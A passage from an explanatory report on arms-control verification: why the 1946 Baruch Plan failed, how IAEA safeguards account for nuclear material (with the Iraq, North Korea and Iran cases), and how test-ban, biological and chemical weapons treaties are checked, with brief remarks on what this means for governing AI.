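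The abstentions were enough to defeat the plan. The commission could only make recommendations, the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, and a control system without the Soviet Union would have been useless anyway. More than three years after the talks began, delegates were still arguing about whether a ban should come with means of enforcement, according to a United Nations record of a General Assembly meeting.

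The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb. Fewer than 20 atomic bombs existed in 1947, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

### Explanations for the failure

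Some accounts treat 1946 as a missed opportunity. The Nuclear Museum's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the report, before Baruch amended it, as a chance to avoid the arms race. If that is right, a better negotiator might have succeeded with the original text.

Historians who have studied the Soviet side mostly think otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe cite David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who find that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945. He did not seem to fear an arms race, opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and saw scientific exchange as a way to get American secrets. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the University of Maryland's introduction to the Soviet documents, says a little more cautiously that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

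Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". A diplomat's recollection after so long is not strong evidence, but it suggests that Stalin's determination was partly a response to what he expected from the Americans. The original report would not have changed that expectation much, since it also left the United States ahead until the end.

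The United States may have designed its terms to be refused. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the historian Shane Maddock considers the Baruch Plan an obvious propaganda ploy, whereas the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it an "early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe take a middle view. They think Baruch believed he was offering as much as the United States safely could, and that he preferred no deal to a weaker one. By mid-1946, in their account, the administration had lost hope and was negotiating mainly to make the Soviet Union look responsible for the failure. The Soviet government was also using the talks for propaganda.

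Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed in their plan, and some of them would have handed over a monopoly that most governments would have fought to keep. Their sincerity did not make the offer acceptable to the Soviet Union. A state that is behind has to consider what happens if the leading state changes its mind halfway, and it cannot rely on the good intentions of the people who drafted the offer. In this case, Baruch had replaced them within three months.

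Secrecy made the American side less willing to bargain. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, because he believed that the United States and its allies could control nearly all the world's uranium. A government that expects to keep its lead that long has less reason to trade it away. Few people could challenge his estimate, because he treated the effort to acquire uranium as a state secret. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled the debate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

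But better information about American estimates would not have made the Soviet Union willing to open its territory. In January 1946, American planners drafted an atomic attack on 17 Soviet cities. They assumed they could use 196 bombs because the military kept the true number from them. The country had only about seven at the end of that year. A survey of Soviet mines and laboratories would have helped them plan such attacks. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have told the United States enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

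They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality in both conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. This is a judgment about a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

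Zaidi and Dafoe also take some encouragement from the episode. A proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, partly because scientists campaigned for it and the public had just lived through a terrible war. Pragmatic officials supported it as well as idealists, but their support was fragile. News of Soviet atomic spies weakened it in February 1946, before Baruch was appointed.

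They warn against applying the case too directly to AI, which is harder to monitor than nuclear material. The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while nobody yet knows where the strategic value of AI would level off. A state that was behind would then have even more reason to distrust the international monopoly on advanced AI that some people have proposed, if the leader kept its own systems until last. In nuclear energy, governments settled for less than the consultants had wanted, founding an agency in 1957 that inspects plants states continue to own.

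## How does the International Atomic Energy Agency check compliance, and where has it failed?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of a speech that President Eisenhower gave at the United Nations in December 1953. By then Britain had its own bomb, and the United States had begun to think that trading nuclear knowledge was more useful than keeping it secret. A state that took the agency's help with reactors, medicine or farming had to promise not to use that help for military purposes and to let inspectors check. People who call for an international AI agency often have the IAEA in mind.

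The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned that offer into a wider bargain. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a bomb before 1967. These five promised not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All the other parties agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, meaning the agency's accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, in return for access to peaceful technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

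This avoided the argument over who should go first that had blocked agreement in 1946, because no state had to hand over a bomb at the start. But it put the strictest rules on the states without weapons. In the five nuclear-weapon states, inspectors can visit only plants they select from a list the government offers, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Even a state without nuclear weapons may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor. The 1946 consultants wanted an international body to own the uranium mines, but full safeguards begin only when the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

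### From the declaration to the Security Council

A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also gives the agency the design of each plant, starting when it decides to build one, so inspectors can work out how someone might remove material and where to measure it.

The plant's operator then keeps accounts. It divides the plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and usually once a year measures what is there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

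material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, it should contain 105 kg. If the operator finds 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The unaccounted-for amount should be zero for fuel assemblies and other countable items, but it rarely is for powders, liquids and gases, because measurements are inexact and some material sticks to the equipment.

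Inspectors check these accounts by measuring a sample. If a store has N containers and a thief would have to empty D of them to get enough material, the number to measure is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the chance of missing every empty one. Suppose that a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg, or four containers. They must measure 44 containers to have a 90% chance of finding an empty one, 16 for a 50% chance, and 6 for a 20% chance. The agency uses all three levels. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a 20% chance was too low to deter cheating, but 50% would be enough. Inspectors need more precise instruments to catch a thief who takes a little from every container.

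Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it can't prevent them from doing so. Some seals have an electronic circuit that logs every opening. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. The IAEA reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

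Inspectors also look for traces of undeclared activities. They wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The particles can show whether someone enriched uranium there, and how far. Before entering a site, the inspectors take samples from their own hands and clothes in the same way, so that they don't blame the host for uranium they brought with them.

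If the agency's director general suspects a violation, he reports it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement and can report the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and the five members that can veto them are the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

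### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The agency measures losses in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, if it had prepared everything else. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, gives the time within which the agency aims to detect a loss:

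| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

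A state that already had plutonium metal could therefore finish the parts well before the month was up. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not strict requirements, and the agency accepted them as such. Lyman adds that the agency may allow itself more time in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

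Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the plutonium industry, uses Japan's Rokkasho plant to show how hard the goals are to meet. The plant was designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. His figures, which come from a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT, imply a yearly output of about 7,500 kg of plutonium. The expected error in such a plant's accounts is 1%, a value the agency's glossary still gives, so one standard error is 75 kg, or more than nine significant quantities.

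If the agency accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard errors, or 123 kg. A theft would have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm only if it were twice that size, about 246 kg, or some 30 significant quantities. If a thief took 8 kg, or one significant quantity, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

Measuring more often makes smaller losses detectable. The plant would handle about 625 kg in a month, so the same calculation gives a detectable loss of about 21 kg. That is still more than two significant quantities, and a thief could avoid detection by taking less each month. Inspectors therefore also have to rely on cameras, seals and radiation monitors to detect losses too small to show up in the accounts.

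In 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected. The newspaper Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg since 1977, so the shortfall was about 3%. Japan later said that most of the missing plutonium had gone into waste or decayed, leaving 59 kg unexplained. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* records that the agency blamed poor measurement in the past and remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

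At Thorp, a British plant whose operator had boasted of near-real-time accounting, a pipe leaked about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium into a sealed part of the building. The accounting staff were the first to notice, after eight months. No theft came to light in either case, but a government planning to steal plutonium could expect to gain months, perhaps years, by arguing about measurements.

### Iraq and the undeclared sites

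Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared sites without reporting a violation. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had not needed to falsify its accounts of declared nuclear material to hide it. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, the research centre inspectors had been visiting. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and most experts considered obsolete.

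The agency already had the right to apply safeguards to all of Iraq's nuclear material, declared or not, but in practice it had concentrated on checking declarations and had few means of finding what a state left out. It began a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts the protocol must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take environmental samples there.

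The protocol is voluntary. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counts 182 states with comprehensive agreements that year, of which 137 had the protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The agency may not have finished evaluating these states, so the narrower conclusion is not an accusation. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that even the protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every secret site.

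States with very little nuclear material can sign a simplified arrangement that suspends most of the checks. The Board replaced the original version in 2005 because it gave inspectors too little access, but fifteen states were still using it in 2024. The IAEA can no longer draw any conclusion about those states (IAEA, 2025).

### North Korea's withdrawal

The dispute with North Korea tested the later steps of the system. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It told the inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but their samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to contain waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

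The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

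This was a case of breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond. Here, other states had more than three years to respond after the inspectors left, and over thirteen after the first warning. The inspectors had done their job, detecting a problem from a few samples. An earlier warning would not have removed the obstacles to a response, because war with North Korea would still have put Seoul, which is within range of its artillery, in great danger, and China would still have been unwilling to let its neighbour collapse.

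### Iran

Iran hid its first enrichment plant until an exiled opposition group revealed it in 2002. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and reported it the next year to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later.

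IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board that swipe samples from three sites Iran had never declared contained man-made uranium particles: Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. In May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that two of these sites and another, Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Environmental sampling had detected traces of the programme, but some twenty years late.

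On June 12, 2025, the Board again found Iran in breach. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on June 13. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of June 13, and the United States joined the attacks on June 22. The agency stopped its work when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA (2026).

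Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, which Grossi said it had no right to do. In September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites. On November 20 the Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day (Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). A second war began on February 28. In June Grossi expected an interim deal between the United States and Iran to get his inspectors into the enrichment sites (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026), but the deal did not get them in.

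On September 9, 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by a vote of 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites but 440 kg of uranium*. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda when the Council met in October to hear Grossi. They could not veto the agenda because that vote was procedural, but they can veto new sanctions.

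By mid-November, inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power station. In its November 13 report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect any loss of such material within a month, but inspectors had not seen it for seventeen months. This doesn't prove that Iran has moved or used it. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had shown no sign of attempts to rebuild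 the bombed plants. But he admitted that the agency did not know where the uranium was or what had happened to it.

Iran now says that inspectors can return only as part of a wider political settlement, and its deputy foreign minister said that it would give no access until its conditions were met and the war had ended for good. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) also quotes the minister's suspicion that the agency wants to inspect the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons worked. He offered no evidence, but the attackers could use any honest report on a bombed tunnel to decide whether to bomb it again. Stalin's government had similar reasons in 1946 to keep foreigners away from its mines and laboratories. Grossi replies that gradual technical steps need not wait for a settlement, and that uncertainty about the uranium is bad for everyone, starting with Iran.

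The Israeli and American bombing of Iran may also have given governments less reason to admit inspectors. Iran had declared most of its enrichment plants and was still under inspection at the time, while North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and built nuclear weapons, has not been attacked.

### Reactor safety

Inspectors who check that none of a plant's fuel is missing do not check safety equipment such as its cooling pumps. The agency handles safety separately, mostly by giving advice. It publishes standards and sends experts to governments that invite them, but a national regulator licenses each reactor and decides whether it may run.

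Governments agreed on binding rules for reporting nuclear accidents only after the Chernobyl disaster. A reactor there exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until April 28, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, the state must now immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the agency, and give the accident's time, place and nature. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

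The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 is meant to prevent accidents at civil nuclear power stations. Its parties must have a licensing system, assess the safety of their plants, prepare for emergencies and keep the regulator's work separate from the promotion of nuclear power. Every three years each government reports on how it is meeting these duties, and the others send questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties, so a government with a poor report risks little more than embarrassment.

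Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and years of peer review had not changed that. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention so that new reactors, and older ones where possible, would have to meet a stricter standard for preventing long-term contamination. The United States and several other countries opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

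The European Union made the closure of eight Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria. All three complied, even though Lithuania got most of its electricity from its reactors. These governments wanted membership more than they wanted the reactors, and the EU helped pay for the closures. Neither convention gives the agency anything comparable to offer or withhold.

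### Promoting and policing

The agency's founders told it both to spread nuclear technology and to prevent its military use. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because it decided that one body should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. The two roles conflict less at the IAEA, because its safeguards inspectors look for missing or hidden material and don't decide whether a plant should exist. The agency's help with nuclear technology also gives poorer states a reason to belong to an organisation that inspects them.

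The agency cannot forbid a state to build a reprocessing plant, even if the plant's accounts could never reveal the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, proposed putting enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control, which would have revived part of the 1946 plan. Governments did not take up the proposal. Sharing technology has also helped at least one state get the bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

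President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Supporters of the system cite this comparison, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kennedy was describing a danger rather than making a forecast, and many of the states that later joined the treaty had never wanted a bomb.

Alliances explain much of why countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States made South Korea and Taiwan give up their weapons efforts in the 1970s by threatening to withdraw its support. Export controls made the work slower and more expensive. After India's test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and under what conditions. These controls did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from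 selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and dismantled them around 1990, when its military threats were receding and white rule was ending. Inspectors had no part in that decision, but their later work gave other countries reason to believe the bombs were gone.

Safeguards probably had an effect of their own. No state is known to have made a bomb from material it took undetected from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq, Iran and Libya built secret plants instead, which slowed them down and risked discovery through defectors, spies and satellites. The inspectors' findings also gave other governments more credible evidence to act on than the claims of a rival's intelligence service.

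Those governments still decided whether to act. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium to as much as 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in breach or report it to the Security Council. It later did both with Iran. South Korea had done far less than Iran and had disclosed the work itself once it accepted the Additional Protocol, but it was also an American ally.

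## What do other arms treaties show about agreements with and without inspection?

Nuclear safeguards work by measuring a rare material. Governments have also tried to forbid nuclear tests, biological weapons and chemical weapons, with very different arrangements for checking:

| Treaty | What it forbids | How states check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Each state uses its own instruments | Testing moved underground |
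| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins for hostile use | No binding checks | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Toxic chemicals as weapons | Declarations and inspections | States destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria hid and used some weapons |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide monitoring network, with inspections once the treaty is in force | Not in force, but only North Korea has openly tested since 1998 |

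### The dispute over underground tests

Fallout from the Castle Bravo test of 1954 turned many people against nuclear testing, and in 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from outside the testing country because radioactive debris drifts across borders. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

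The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over how many inspections a test ban should allow. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, says officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many were necessary.

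The remaining gap probably mattered less than the argument suggests. Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors chose which ones to investigate at random, seven visits would give a 7% chance of inspecting any particular tremor, and three would give 3%. Both are far below the 25% needed to deter cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. With either number of visits, inspectors would have needed good intelligence to choose the right sites.

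On July 2, 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but also stopped insisting that any ban cover every kind of nuclear test (Arms Control Association, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Negotiators then left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 12 days (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

The treaty reduced fallout but did little to limit the arms race. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, thinks it did slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* counts 2,058 explosions. Most came after the treaty, and nearly all of those were underground.

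### Listening for explosions

The 1996 treaty closed this gap by banning all nuclear explosions, and its negotiators designed a network to detect them. *Verification Regime*, from the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, lists 337 facilities, more than 90% of them already running. They include 170 seismic stations, which record shockwaves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for explosions in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations, which pick up airborne sound too low for people to hear. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and 16 laboratories analyse the samples.

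An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore produce strong compression waves but relatively weak surface waves, and analysts compare the two to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. They can work out where the event happened by comparing when the waves reach different stations. A station's host country usually maintains it, as Physics Today's *A new era of nuclear test verification* explains, but if a government tampered with its own station, stations in neighbouring countries could still detect a test.

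A large chemical explosion produces much the same shockwaves as a nuclear one, but detecting radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear. Nuclear fission produces this xenon, and because it hardly reacts with anything, some of it can seep up through cracks in the rock and drift away on the wind.

The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. CTBTO's *DPRK Nuclear Tests* reports that 94 seismic and two infrasound stations registered the February 2013 test, and that member states had data before North Korea announced it. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2013) places it within an area of 181 square kilometres, compared with 880 for the first test in 2006. The stations detected no xenon from the explosion until almost eight weeks after the test, when more than 99.9% of its xenon-133, the main isotope they monitor, had decayed.

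Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, puts the smallest explosion the system can reliably detect at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. A state can muffle a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In an American experiment in 1966, this weakened the signal about seventyfold. At that rate, a bomb of 35,000 tonnes, more than twice the size of Hiroshima's, would produce the same signal as one of 500 tonnes. But a state would find it very hard to dig such a large cavity in secret, so the largest test it could hide this way is probably much smaller.

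### An accusation without inspectors

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a muffled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan 720 km away had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but a single explosion. China called the claim "entirely unfounded" and an excuse to resume American testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. Floyd (2026) replied that the monitoring system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, but that he could not say with confidence what had caused them.

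Inspectors could have drilled for radioactive material at the site, but they have no right to go there until the treaty is in force. All 44 named states with nuclear reactors must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, which made the Lop Nur accusation, and China, which it accused. Those two, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The ninth, Russia, revoked its ratification in November 2023 and cited the American failure to ratify, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests.

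President Trump has threatened to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, argues in his October speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that resuming tests would be a disaster even if China had tested, because others would follow. He suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites. On September 30 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The CTBTO (2026) also planned an inspection exercise in Namibia that year, its first full one since 2014.

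The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatures, and countries have largely observed its ban even though it is not legally in force. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to the treaty and how much to technical progress. The United States has data from more than a thousand past tests and now checks its warheads with computer simulations, so it gives up less by not testing than it would have in 1963.

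### A biological ban without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials thought them of little military use. Because less was at stake, governments were willing to ban them without inspection in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no list of forbidden germs and allows any germ or toxin in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so a flask of anthrax that is legal in a vaccine laboratory can be illegal in a weapons laboratory. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), the convention has 189 parties, whose only regular exchange of information is a voluntary yearly declaration.

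The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too.

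In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected otherwise, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to visit. The full size of the Soviet weapons programme came out only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the likely day of the leak.

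Governments began negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants, and received occasional visits. An accusation could have led to an investigation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that amendments could not fix it. It argued that the visits would not catch a violator and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' commercial secrets.

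American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A company's advantage can depend largely on a particular strain of microbe or how it is grown, and an inspector could carry off the strain on a cotton swab. Companies also feared that even a mistaken suspicion of making weapons would ruin their reputations. The US government had secrets too. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the government had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without germs, for defensive research that it had not declared to other governments.

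The American case against the protocol was partly right. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a few cells, so inspectors have no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium to look for, and staff can sterilise the equipment before a visit. But United Nations inspectors uncovered much of Iraq's biological programme in the 1990s. They found that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals needed and could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. Those inspectors, however, had the Security Council's authority over a defeated country and far greater powers than the 2001 draft would have granted.

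States took up compliance and verification again in 2022, as one of seven topics for a new working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. After the group's August 2026 session, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that it had five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference. Delegates had made progress on a body to follow new science but remained divided over export controls, because some states want easier access to materials and expertise while others want to keep the right to refuse. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and AI-enabled threats.

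Without inspectors, an innocent state also has no good way to clear itself. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 secretive biological laboratories around the world in breach of the convention. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he published no evidence. In 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate similar claims about laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it.

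### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each party first declares its weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The strictest rules apply to chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin. A state may keep no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for research, medicine and defence.

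Inspectors check weapons stocks and watch their destruction. They also visit ordinary factories, usually with two to five days' notice, to compare the equipment and records with the declaration. They make about 240 such visits in a normal year, and nearly 5,000 plants are eligible. If they analyse a sample, they can set the instrument to report only whether the sample contains a chemical relevant to the convention, so a company need not reveal everything it makes.

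This is one reason the chemical industry accepted inspection when drug companies would not. Chemical manufacturers had also helped design and test the inspection procedures. Companies also risked losing business if their countries did not join, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members.

Routine visits cover only declared plants. If a government suspects a hidden one, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, but it must then find another way to answer the accusation. On paper, these rules are close to what the United States had wanted from the Soviet Union in the test-ban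 talks.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of a site. If the host has time to clean up, a failed search could also make a guilty state look innocent.

Chemical weapons inspections have worked best on weapons that states admitted having. Under inspection, states destroyed all the roughly 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Russia, which held the largest stock, finished in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Both had already decided to get rid of these ageing weapons, so inspectors mainly gave other countries reason to believe the weapons had been destroyed.

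### Syria

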